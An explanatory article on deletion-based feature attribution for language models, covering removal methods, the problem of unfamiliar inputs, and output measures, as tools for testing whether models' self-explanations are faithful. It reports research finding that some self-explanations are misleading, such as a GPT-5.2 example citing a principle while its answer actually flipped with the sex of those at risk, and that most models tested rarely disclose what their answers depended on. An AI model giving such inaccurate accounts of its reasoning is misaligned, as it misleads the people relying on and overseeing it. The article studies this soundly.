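# Deletion-based feature attribution for language models, and how it is used to check their self-explanations

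## What deletion-based attribution and self-explanations are

Deletion-based feature attribution measures how much each part of an input affected a language model's output. An experimenter removes one part of the input, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. A self-explanation is text the model generates to identify what its answer depended on, such as the word "superb" in a film review it has just classified as positive. Self-explanations are easy to obtain and often convincing, and deletion is one way to test them.

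### Tokens and log-probabilities

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a tokenizer can break "spending" into "sp" and "ending" (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023, *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*). Given the tokens of a prompt, the model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) gives a five-token input for which a good model assigns the highest probability to "Berlin", a much smaller one to "Bonn" and a still smaller one to "Paris". A program picks one token from this distribution and appends it to the sequence. The model then computes a new distribution for the next position, and the process repeats until the program picks a special stop token.

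A language model can pick each token at random, weighted by probability, or greedily, by always taking the most probable token. With random picking, two runs on the same prompt can end in different answers. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper on self-explanations, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn against treating a single run as definitive evidence. This matters for deletion, which compares two runs and attributes the difference to the missing text.

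The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability. It is 0 when the probability is 1 and negative otherwise. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), a guide for developers, gives an example that asks for a label for the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot". The log-probabilities in the sample output are −0.0214 for "Neutral" (about 97.9%), −4.8219 for "Positive" (about 0.8%) and −5.6293 for "Negative" (about 0.4%).

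Logarithms are convenient because most answers have more than one token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it. In logarithms the product becomes a sum, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) derives from the chain rule of probability:

log P(answer | prompt) = log P(t₁ | prompt) + log P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) + …

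Miglani and colleagues score a target answer, the output whose dependence on the prompt someone wants to explain, by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, their log-probabilities are −0.69 and −1.61, so the score is −2.30, which is the log of the answer's probability, 0.1.

A model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer. In OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), GPT-4o had to judge whether a biographical article contained enough information to answer a question. It answered "True" with a probability of 99.59%, although the article covered the question only in part.

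### The deletion formula

A feature attribution is a list of scores, one for each unit of the input, that gives how much the unit contributed to the output. A unit is whatever the experimenter removes as a whole: a token, a word, a sentence, a document. The simplest version removes each unit alone and keeps all the others, which gives it the name leave-one-out. The score is

a(i) = f(x) − f(x without i)

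Here x is the full input, i is the unit, and f is a number taken from the model's output, such as the log-probability of the target answer. The result, a(i), is the deletion score of unit i.

In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) illustrate the formula with the review "I really like this movie". Suppose the target answer is "positive" and f is its log-probability. This table uses invented probabilities to show the arithmetic.

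| Word removed | Text the model receives | Probability of "positive" | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | I really like this movie | 0.95 | |
| I | really like this movie | 0.96 | −0.01 |
| really | I like this movie | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| like | I really this movie | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| this | I really like movie | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| movie | I really like this | 0.94 | 0.01 |

The score for "like" is ln 0.95 − ln 0.60, or −0.05 + 0.51 = 0.46. The negative score for "I" means that the model gave "positive" a slightly higher probability when "I" was deleted.

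Removing "like" lowers the probability of "positive" by 0.35, but "positive" remains the likelier label at 0.60, so a large deletion score does not imply that the answer changed. The size of the score also depends on f. If "negative" is the only other label, its probability rises by the same 0.35, from 0.05 to 0.40. In log-probability, however, the score for "negative" is −2.08, more than four times the size of the score for "positive". Part of the drop for "positive" could also come from the broken grammar of "I really this movie".

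Huang and colleagues had no access to ChatGPT's token probabilities, so they asked the model to write a confidence between 0 and 1 beside its label and used that number as f. Deletion requires only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on commercial systems where an outsider cannot compute gradients (the slopes of the model's output with respect to its input), which another family of attribution methods uses. Removing words one at a time can miss words that matter only in combination, so methods such as LIME and Shapley values remove many combinations of words.

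### From grey squares to erased words

The idea came to text from image recognition. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier was locating the object in a photograph or relying on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if the ball in the picture was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball".

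For text, Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, defined an "omission score", which measures how far a network's internal representation of a sentence moves when a word is left out. Later that year, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, proposed erasure as a general method. They erased dimensions of word vectors, hidden units, and whole input words. The deletion tests that people now run on language models developed from the erasure of input words. Their models were recurrent networks, much smaller than today's language models, that assigned labels and generated no text.

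Li and colleagues measured a word's importance in film reviews by erasing it and computing the relative change in the log-probability of the correct sentiment label, averaged over the test sentences that contained the word. In their most accurate network, "masterpiece" scored 104, "sweetest" 47 and "dreadful" 44. The published scores are positive where erasing the word hurt the prediction, although the printed formula gives the opposite sign. Because the measure is relative, it becomes very large when the network was almost certain of the correct label before the erasure, so these scores are not comparable with the plain differences in the table above.

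Li and colleagues also found the negative scores useful. Erasing "revelatory" from the negative review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams" reduced the network's error on that sentence by about 90%. The network had evidently treated the word as a sign of a positive review without accounting for the concession around it. In another experiment, on hotel reviews, they trained a second network to search for the smallest set of words whose removal would change the predicted rating.

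Li and colleagues scored words against the correct label because one of their aims was to find errors. Explaining a model's answer requires computing f for the answer the model gave, whether or not it was correct.

### Forms of self-explanation

Herrewijnen and colleagues use "self-explanation" for natural-language text that a model generates to rationalize its own decision. It comes in several forms, and they make different kinds of claim:

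- A list of highlighted words. Madsen and colleagues (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, prompt the model to list the words without which nobody could determine the sentiment of a paragraph. Models also do this unprompted. Huang and colleagues show ChatGPT classing a review of a *Lord of the Rings* film as positive and pointing to the phrases "gorgeously elaborate", "expanded vision" and "Middle-earth".
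- Importance scores. Huang and colleagues asked for a number between −1 and 1 for every word and punctuation mark. For "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education", ChatGPT wrote 0.75 for "entertainment" and "education", 0.5 for "Offers" and "rare", and 0 for everything else.
- A sentence that names what the answer relied on, such as "I based this mainly on the patient's age". A close relative is the counterfactual, a statement of how the input would have to differ for the answer to change.
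- Reasoning that the model writes before the answer, usually called chain of thought. In an example from Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, the task is to predict a purchase from a product review. The reasoning counts "expensive" as negative and "high quality" and "very useful" as positive, and concludes that the customer will buy.

The importance scores look just like a feature attribution, but they were not computed by removing parts of the input. ChatGPT generated "0.75" the same way it generates any other text.

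A language model computes each new token from all the tokens before it, so reasoning written before the answer becomes part of the input and can change the answer, while an explanation written afterwards cannot. The request for an explanation, however, is in the prompt from the start and can affect the answer in either order. On 100 film reviews, Huang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 92% when ChatGPT only had to classify, 88% when it had to classify and then score the words, and 85% when it had to score the words first. These gaps are only three to seven reviews, but Huang and colleagues still treated each prompt as a separate model. When they computed deletion scores to compare with a self-explanation, they kept the instruction to explain in both runs.

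### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes the process that produced the model's output. Earlier work had often conflated the two.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference between a useful explanation and a faithful one with an imaginary system that highlights words in the input. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better at their task, because they could tell from the highlights whether the model was right. Yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides. So an explanation can be useful, and can pass a test with human users, while being entirely unfaithful.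 For Jacovi and Goldberg, the worst case may be a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's reasoning.

There are reasons to expect language models to do better on plausibility than on faithfulness. Agarwal and colleagues point out that models are trained on vast amounts of human writing and then on human feedback, which both favour text that reads like good human reasoning. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how that process ran. Results in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) weaken this second argument. They tested whether an explanation helps another model predict how the explained model will answer a similar question. A model's own explanation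 helped more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when that model was stronger. They interpret this as a sign that models have some privileged self-knowledge. The faithfulness of a given self-explanation therefore seems to need measuring.

There are no known correct explanations to compare a model's explanations against. People can read a review and agree on its sentiment. They can also mark the words that make it positive, but those marks show why a human reader would call it positive, and a model may have reached that label differently. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to evaluate faithfulness, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can collect correct explanations to train on. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations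 of Large Language Models* (2025) instead uses a "pseudo-ground truth", built from the input word that an attribution method ranks as most influential. This substitute is only as good as the attribution method used to build it.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for grading how faithful a kind of explanation is, for a given model, task and range of inputs, rather than calling it simply faithful or unfaithful. They reason that any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails.

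Mayne and colleagues illustrate the practical problem with two heart patients whose records differ only in age. The model gives them different diagnoses because of age, so a faithful explanation should mention it. Across 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, between 5% and 15% of self-explanations were what they call highly misleading, meaning that all five of the models that read the explanation mispredicted the explained model's answer to a closely related question. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the sexes were exchanged.

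Suppose a doctor has a language model's diagnosis for one patient, along with the model's explanation that the diagnosis was based on chest pain. With no matched second record to compare, the doctor needs another way to check whether the explanation is true.

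## Choosing what to delete and how to remove it

The doctor first has to decide what to delete from the record to test whether the diagnosis depended on chest pain. Deleting the words "chest pain" may not be enough if a nurse's note also describes the patient holding his chest. The doctor then has to decide what, if anything, to put in place of the deleted text. Both decisions affect the deletion scores.

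### Units

Leave-one-out takes one run for the full text and one for each unit, so smaller units require more runs. The table shows roughly how many runs are needed for an invented prompt with three documents of ten sentences each, about 600 words in total. The last row is for a hint, an answer that an experimenter suggests in the prompt, such as "A professor thinks it is B".

| Unit | Runs | How the scores read | A claim they can check |
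|---|---|---|---|
| Token | about 800 | Poorly, because many tokens are pieces of words | Hardly any, since self-explanations name words |
| Word | about 600 | Easily, but a meaning spread over several words gets lost | "The key word was 'superb'" |
| Phrase | about 150 | Much as people state reasons | "The reviewer found the climb worth it" |
| Sentence | 31 | Easily, but without showing which part mattered | "I relied on the sentence about her medication" |
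| Document | 4 | Coarsely | "My answer comes from the second document" |
| Hint | 2 | As a single result | "I did not use the professor's suggestion" |

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, work with sentences to reduce computation. More computation is needed when an experimenter has to estimate probabilities by sampling. The tool *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) requests ten responses for every altered prompt and uses the share that pass a test, such as containing "no", as the probability.

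When checking a self-explanation, though, saving compute matters less than choosing a unit of deletion that matches the factor named in the explanation. If a model's explanation lists the patient's age as a reason for its answer, deleting "67-year-old" is a poor test when the next sentence mentions his retirement. The unit should include everything in the record that indicates his age.

Word-level deletion fails in a different way on an example sentence from Boyle and colleagues, which describes a hard journey and adds that "the incredible view at the top made it worth it". The phrase "made it worth it" gives the favourable verdict. Deleting only "made", or only one "it", leaves a clumsy sentence with the same verdict, so each word could get a small score even though the phrase decides the answer.

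CafGa's users can start from words, sentences or paragraphs and then define their own units, as long as these do not overlap. In the worked example, a customer does not want raw meat, and GPT-4o-mini correctly decides not to recommend a restaurant that serves only steak tartare. With sentences as units, the two sentences containing these facts scored highest, but the user could not tell whether the model had taken into account that tartare was the only dish. The user then split the sentences into phrases such as "specialize in steak tartare" and "signature and only dish", which also scored highly.

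The new units also raised the explanation's fidelity score from 0.77 to 0.96. CafGa computes fidelity by removing the highest-scoring units first, or adding them first to an empty input, and tracking how fast the model's answer changes. It counts the words removed or added rather than the units, because otherwise large units would have an advantage.

Users who redraw the units after seeing the scores may keep going until the explanation looks right. Boyle and colleagues offer the fidelity score as a guard against this. In their user study, four experts preferred explanations with human-made units in 64% of comparisons, against 28% and 8% for two automatic methods. This is evidence from a very small group that the explanations were more plausible, but it does not show that they were more faithful. When checking a self-explanation, it seems safer to fix the units before computing any scores.

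Deleting larger units can reveal effects that people would be unlikely to look for when deleting single words. Miglani and colleagues gave a model four labelled film reviews as examples and asked it to classify a fifth, which was clearly positive. They treated each labelled review as one unit and scored it by removing it in many combinations with the others. All four examples lowered the model's confidence in "Positive", and the only positive one, "I loved it, it was an amazing story!", lowered it the most.

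### What stays fixed

Some parts of the prompt define the task, so deleting them changes what the model is doing. CafGa keeps these parts in a template with a slot for the text under study. In the restaurant example, the template holds the question and the instruction to answer "yes" or "no". Without that instruction, the model might start by discussing tartare, and the probability of "no" as its first word would drop sharply for reasons unrelated to the customer's tastes. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) also leave such text intact. Four of their six datasets pair a document with a query, and they never replace words in the query because it often specifies how the model should process the document.

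Chat models also need their formatting. The program around the model inserts markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, and an experimenter who splits the raw token sequence into units can delete a marker by accident. The model then receives input that no longer looks like a conversation.

These rules do not apply when the explanation is about one of the fixed parts. If a model's explanation for a brief answer is that it was instructed to be brief, that instruction is the unit to delete.

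### Ways of removing a unit

Miglani and colleagues use the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". The table shows five ways to remove "Palm Coast" from the prompt's first sentence, with ■ standing for a filler token.

| Removal method | Text the model receives | Grammar | Length and position | What the model can still infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting out | Dave lives in, FL and is a lawyer. | Broken | Shorter, and all later words move forward | Florida |
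| Filler tokens | Dave lives in ■ ■, FL and is a lawyer. | Broken | Unchanged | Florida, and roughly how long the name was |
| Text from another model | Dave lives in Fort Myers, FL and is a lawyer. | Intact | About the same | A Florida town much like the original |
| Substitute chosen by a person | Dave lives in Seattle, FL and is a lawyer. | Intact, but the place does not fit | About the same | Florida, with a misleading city |
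| Neutral rewording | Dave lives in a town in FL and is a lawyer. | Intact | Slightly longer | Florida, and that he lives in a town |

None of the five methods removes "FL" along with "Palm Coast". If the model predicts golf because it associates Florida with golf, "Palm Coast" can get a low score under every method because "FL" still supplies the same information. Miglani and colleagues suggest removing such correlated pieces together, here the city with the state and the name "Dave" with "His". Their example code lists "Seattle" as the replacement for the city and "WA" for the state, so replacing both also avoids the mismatched "Seattle, FL" that results from replacing only the city.

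With a substitute, the score measures the difference between the effects of the original text and its replacement. If Palm Coast and Seattle make golf equally likely, swapping one for the other gives a score of zero even though the model used the city. One remedy is to draw replacements from a list, such as common first names in place of "Dave", so that the result does not depend on one arbitrary choice.

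Filler tokens avoid that problem but can have their own meaning. Walker and Ewetz replace a sentence with end-of-text tokens, which normally mark where a text stops, so a model may make less use of the text before them. An experimenter with access to the model's internals can instead leave the unit in place and block every other position from using it. Hase and colleagues do this by editing the model's attention mask.

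*ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) replaces tokens with predictions from RoBERTa, a separate model trained to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. At each step, it replaces a random 30% of the tokens and measures how much the target token's probability drops in the model being explained. It then raises the scores of the replaced tokens by an amount that depends on the drop and lowers the others correspondingly. It stops when replacing the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores still leaves the target among the explained model's top three predictions.

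The main weakness of this approach is that a good fill-in model may restore what the experimenter meant to remove. For "I really like this movie", it could easily replace "like" with "love". The sentence would still be positive, so "like" would look unimportant.

### The unfamiliar-input objection

The main objection to deletion is that the altered text may be unlike anything in the model's training data. The change in output may then reflect the damage to the text rather than the loss of the deleted information.

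*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) shows that models can behave strangely when words are deleted from their input. Feng, Wallace and colleagues repeatedly removed the least important word from an input as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. One model, given a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", gave the right answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was cut to the single word "did", it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. Across three tasks, the shortened inputs averaged about two words. People given paragraphs with shortened questions scored 32 on a measure of answer overlap, compared with 81 for the full questions.

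Deleting a word can also leave a model's confidence high when it should fall. In another example, a paragraph gave separate practice grounds for the Panthers and the Broncos, and the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" Nobody can answer that without the team's name, yet "Broncos" ranked as the least important word, and removing it barely changed the model's confidence. Feng and colleagues blame the model rather than the deletion method, because the low score correctly reveals that the model neglected the name. But a reader can't determine from the score alone whether the model ignored "Broncos" in the full question or only failed to become less certain once the name was gone.

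Hase and colleagues reject the usual form of the objection, which they trace to Hooker and colleagues. They argue that, for a single trained model, replacing part of the input is unambiguously what caused the prediction to change. Asking what the model would have done if it had been trained on such inputs is asking about a different model.

Their own objection is that people expect importance scores to reflect what a model learned from its data, but on unfamiliar inputs the output also depends on accidents such as the model's random initial weights. Their example is a classifier trained on single words labelled positive or negative. Masking the word leaves only a mask token, which the model never saw in training. Every deletion score therefore compares its prediction for the word with a prediction it had no data to learn. This seems the stronger argument, because it applies even when the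 deletion score is calculated correctly.

### Replies to the objection

The simplest way to limit the damage from deletion is to remove units whose absence leaves normal text. A patient record still reads normally with one sentence removed, but not with every "the" removed. Choosing units this way requires no access to the model, although removing a sentence can still leave a later "this" with nothing to refer to.

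The evidence is mixed on whether filled-in text also helps. Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers and removed the same random tokens, from 20% to 80% of each input, in five ways. They took a smaller loss of accuracy as a sign that the altered inputs were more familiar to the model. Mask tokens and blocked attention did best. Cutting tokens out lowered accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention did, and setting the tokens' vectors to zero lowered it by up to 10.5 points more than masking did. Averaging the prediction over text that a language model had filled in was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. Accuracy is an imperfect measure of familiarity, since a fluent replacement can point to a different label. For example, replacing "superb" with "terrible" produces a familiar sentence with the opposite meaning. The success of mask tokens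 may also not carry over to chat models, because BERT and RoBERTa's original training included mask tokens throughout.

Zhao and Shan tested three sources of replacement tokens on six generative models: RoBERTa, random tokens, and random words of the same part of speech. RoBERTa's replacements needed an average of 108 to 364 steps, depending on the model, compared with more than 3,000 for random tokens. However, they did not produce clearly more faithful attributions, and random tokens scored higher for all six models on one of the two faithfulness measures. Both measures zero parts of the token vectors, so they test the attribution scores on inputs damaged in a different way.

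The choice of output measure mattered more than the replacement text in a test by Walker and Ewetz. They extended ReAGent to whole sentences and compared it with replacement by end-of-text tokens. They used maths problems padded with the words "Unrelated sentence." and measured how many of the necessary sentences received roughly a fair share of the attribution. On four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, ReAGent scored between 0.20 and 0.31, and end-of-text tokens scored between 0.19 and 0.26. The end-of-text scores rose to between 0.37 and 0.44 when they measured the shift in all next-token probabilities instead of the drop for the generated tokens.

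A more thorough solution is to train the model on altered inputs so that they become familiar. For each input in a training batch, Hase and colleagues added a copy with at least half of its tokens removed and the original label kept. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average for normal inputs and rose by up to 22.9 points for altered ones, and the differences between removal methods almost vanished.

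The retraining also reduced the measured effect of deletion. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, removing the most damaging words a random search found lowered confidence by 56 points in ordinary models and by 32 in the retrained ones. Hase and colleagues see this as a sign that unfamiliar inputs had distorted the larger figure. Part of the difference may come from the training itself, which rewards a model for keeping its answer when most of the text is gone.

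Feng and colleagues took the opposite approach, training their models to be uncertain on the nonsensical shortened inputs. The shortest question that preserved an answer then grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words on average, with no loss of accuracy on full questions. The two remedies train models to behave differently when information is missing, so a model's deletion scores will depend on which one was used. With either remedy, the scores describe the retrained model, but someone checking a commercial chatbot cannot retrain it and needs to know about the model as it is.

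Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make familiarity a formal requirement in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They define an attribution as faithful if it meets two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement means its scores predict the effect of changing the input, within a stated tolerance. Validity means the model's training covered the kind of change used to define the scores. Replacing a token with a mask token is valid for a model trained on masked text, but they argue that ordinary next-token training provides no such baseline.

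Their own model, Steerling-8B, learns by restoring masked tokens. Because training hides a varying share of the text, the mask token comes to represent "no information at this position". This is the most direct answer to the objection, but the model has to be built for this purpose from the start. The approach is also largely untested so far. Steerling's input scores come from a gradient method that uses the mask as its starting point, not from deletion, and the four interpretability metrics that Madsen and colleagues report evaluate the model's internal concepts, not the input scores.

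### Recognising damage in the results

With an ordinary chat model, the simplest way to check whether a deletion has broken the text is to read the model's reply. If the model replies that the message seems to be cut off, the probability of the original diagnosis will drop sharply, but only because the text is broken. A refusal to diagnose is evidence that the deleted symptoms mattered if the model refuses because the record lists no symptoms, but not if it refuses because it can't make sense of the record. An experimenter can't distinguish these cases from log-probabilities alone.

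Large scores for words such as "the" or "of" usually mean that deleting them damaged the grammar. A large score for "not" may instead reflect its meaning, since deleting it can reverse a sentence. Deletion can also remove too little, so that the model can still guess the missing content. Several units that state the same fact then tend to score near zero. If the deleted words were replaced with filled-in text, the experimenter can check directly whether the replacements are synonyms.

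It also helps to delete irrelevant text of about the same length, such as the "Unrelated sentence." that Walker and Ewetz put in their maths problems. If deleting the irrelevant text lowers the probability of the answer as much as deleting the mention of chest pain does, the chest-pain score is not evidence that the symptom mattered.

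## Measuring the change in a generated answer

If the doctor's model were a classifier, f could be the probability of the diagnosis it gave. A chat model produces text instead. It might output "Probably angina" when the record includes chest pain, and "This could be angina, but an ECG would help" when chest pain is deleted. Whether the answer changed, and by how much, depends on the output measure. The table lists five measures and the model access each one needs.

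| Output measure | What the experimenter compares | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of a fixed answer | How likely the original answer is with and without the unit | Probabilities for text that the experimenter supplies |
| Divergence | The full next-token distributions with and without the unit | The probability of every token in the vocabulary |
| Share of matching answers | Several new answers generated without the unit | Returned text only |
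| Text similarity | The wording of answers generated with and without the unit | Returned text only |
| Stated confidence | A number that the model writes beside its answer | Returned text only |

### Scoring the original answer again

The option closest to the classifier case keeps the original answer as the target. The experimenter removes the unit, appends the original answer to the altered prompt, and records the probability the model gives each answer token, without having the model generate new text.

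Suppose an answer has two tokens. Their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.9 when the prompt includes a source document, and 0.2 and 0.9 when it does not.

With the source: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

Without the source: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

The probability falls by 0.54, from 0.72 to 0.18. The log-probability falls by ln 0.72 − ln 0.18 = ln 4, or about 1.39, so the source made the answer four times as likely.

An answer whose probability fell from 0.0072 to 0.0018 would get the same score of 1.39, although the drop in probability is only 0.0054. The score depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is useful for long answers because any particular wording of fifty tokens is improbable, even when the model would give the same content almost every time. For short answers, it makes sense to report the drops in both log-probability and probability, since the drop in log-probability can be large even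 if the answer was never likely.

The whole drop in this example comes from the first token. Given that token, the next one is just as likely without the source, much as "Palm" already makes "Coast" likely. In longer answers, the early tokens can supply much of the information that the deletion removed.

The main weakness of this measure is that it scores only one wording of the answer. If deleting a unit leads the model to write "angina pectoris" instead of "angina", the log-probability of the original answer falls even though the diagnosis is the same.

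These probabilities can also be hard to access. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) notes that they are easy to obtain when a model runs locally rather than through a chatbot or a vendor's interface. Some commercial services return log-probabilities for the tokens the model picks and a few alternatives. That can be enough to score a one-word label, but not a longer target answer that the model no longer generates after the deletion.

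Shilpika and colleagues also change what it means to remove a token. They average over every token that could have stood in its place:

A(i) = log [ P(answer | prompt) / Σₜ P(answer | prompt with t in place of i) · P(t | rest of the prompt) ]

The last factor gives more weight to replacements that fit the rest of the prompt. A language model predicts each token only from the text before it, so Bayes' rule is needed to account for the text after the replacement. The weight of a replacement t is the probability of t given the text before it, times the probability of the text after it once t is in place, divided by the sum of these products over all candidates.

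This avoids the arbitrary choice of a single substitute, such as Seattle for Palm Coast, but the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, which can contain more than 100,000 tokens. The method also shares a weakness with fill-in models. When the rest of the prompt makes a token easy to guess, the most likely replacement is the original token, so the score is close to zero. Most near-zero scores in their experiments belonged to tokens that the rest of the prompt largely determined.

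A negative score means the alternatives, on average, made the answer more likely than the original token did. One prompt contained a short text about the Cassini space probe, introduced by the word "Passage", and a question about its launch year. A small Llama model gave the year and then produced rambling text about declarative sentences. The token "age" in "Passage" had a negative score, and the model favoured "entence" as its replacement. Replacing "Passage" with "Sentence" produced a more coherent answer, and so did the nonsense word "Passentence". The study covers only seven prompts and eight models with fewer than two billion parameters each, so such cases illustrate the score but do not validate it.

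### Comparing whole distributions

The log-probability of an answer ignores how the model redistributes the remaining probability. A divergence compares the two next-token distributions as a whole. Let P be the distribution with the unit and Q the distribution without it. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σₜ P(t) log [P(t) / Q(t)]

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, M:

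JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Suppose that only one other token is possible at the first position in the two-token example, so that P is (0.8, 0.2) and Q is (0.2, 0.8). In bits, using base-2 logarithms, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is 1.2 and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.28. If removing the source had cut the first token's probability to 0.0001, the Kullback-Leibler divergence would be about 9.9 bits and the Jensen-Shannon divergence 0.61. The Kullback-Leibler divergence has no upper limit, so one such token can dominate the score of a long answer, whereas the Jensen-Shannon divergence never exceeds 1 bit per position.

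Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, use this measure to find which sentence of a retrieved text an answer came from. They keep the model's answer fixed, remove one sentence at a time and add up the Jensen-Shannon divergence over the answer's tokens. In one example, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was given an encyclopedia passage and answered "A mosquito has two wings." The sentence mentioning "a pair of wings" ranked highest, and the token "two" contributed the most to its score.

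MuSiQue is a set of questions whose contexts average about 94 sentences. The dataset marks the sentence that supports each answer, and the method picked that sentence about 10.7% more accurately on average than earlier methods, while running up to three times as fast. Matching these marks is not a pure test of faithfulness, because a model could have known the answer from training without using the marked sentence. On the same questions, the Jensen-Shannon divergence gave a better balance of accuracy and computation than the Kullback-Leibler divergence and three other distance measures.

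When every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, Li and colleagues would report that the model used no evidence from the text, rather than name the highest-scoring sentence. This seems sensible for irrelevant passages, but sentences can also score this low because they repeat one another.

A divergence also has no sign, so removing a sentence that made the answer less likely can produce as large a score as removing one that made it more likely. An experimenter who wants to know the direction of the effect needs the log-probability as well. Computing a divergence also requires more access to the model, because it uses the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each position. In Walker and Ewetz's padded maths problems, however, a Kullback-Leibler score identified the necessary sentences better than a drop in log-probability did, so the extra information can be useful.

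### Sampling new answers

An experimenter who sees only the returned text can delete the unit, sample several answers, and count how many match the original answer, much as the tool CafGa does. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, turned this into a rule that works on commercial models. They used it to check whether models correctly disclose what their answers depended on, and found that most of the models they tested rarely did.

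The rule applies to units that point to a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion or a search result. The experimenter generates one answer with the unit present and four without it, and then assigns a label:

- The unit is influential if the original answer matches the unit's answer and at most one of the four new answers does.
- It is non-influential if at least three of the four new answers match the unit's answer, or if the original answer never matched it.
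- If the original answer matches and exactly two of the four do, the unit stays unscored.

In one example, the user asked which character Patrick Duffy played in *Dallas* and wrongly suggested J.R. Ewing. A Qwen model answered "J.R. Ewing" with the suggestion and "Bobby Ewing" in all four runs without it, so the suggestion was influential. In another, the user asked how many houses a game of Monopoly contains and suggested 32. The model gave that answer with and without the suggestion, so the suggestion was non-influential.

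Four answers are a small sample. Suppose the original answer matches the unit's, and the model would give that answer half the time without the unit. The number of matches among four new answers then follows a binomial distribution, with a 31% chance of zero or one match ((1 + 4)/16), a 38% chance of exactly two (6/16), and a 31% chance of three or four. The table gives the same calculation for other match rates.

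| True match rate without the unit | Influential | Unscored | Non-influential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 95% | 5% | under 1% |
| 0.25 | 74% | 21% | 5% |
| 0.50 | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| 0.75 | 5% | 21% | 74% |
| 0.90 | under 1% | 5% | 95% |

The labels are therefore reliable when the model nearly always or almost never gives the answer on its own, and close to arbitrary in between. Zhou and colleagues mostly avoided the middle range, since only 1% to 6% of user suggestions stayed unscored. In a simulation that drew new sets of four answers from the estimated match rates, 97% to 98% of labels stayed the same, compared with about 95% for answers that agreed with the suggestion. Their conclusions also held under a stricter rule that required zero matches for "influential" and four for "non-influential". These figures come from short-answer questions about trivia and common misconceptions, and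 a diagnosis from an ambiguous record could easily fall in the middle range.

Sampling also misses small effects. A unit that raises the chance of an answer from 0.9 to 1 will usually count as non-influential, although its log-probability score would be positive. Estimating a match rate near 0.5 to within about 0.1 takes roughly 100 answers per unit, so testing a long list of units takes a lot of compute.

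The rule also misses the influence of a wrong suggestion that prompts the model to correct it and settle on a third answer. The suggestion changed the output, but the rule labels it non-influential because the model did not adopt it. The rule also does not apply directly to chest pain, which is evidence for a diagnosis rather than a suggested diagnosis. For chest pain, the doctor could instead count how often the new answers match the original diagnosis.

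Searching for a string of characters can wrongly count an answer as a match. For example, "Vivaldi wrote it, not Bach" contains the name Bach but rejects it. Zhou and colleagues use another language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, as the judge. Two people who labelled 100 answers agreed with it on 89% and 99% of them. The judge's mistakes can still change whether a suggestion is labelled influential. One question asked what keeps falling in a Burt Bacharach song, and the user suggested "Raindrops". Without the suggestion, the model answered "rain" three times and "raindrops" once. The judge counted only one match, so the suggestion looked influential even though the model gave much the same answer without it.

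### Text similarity and stated confidence

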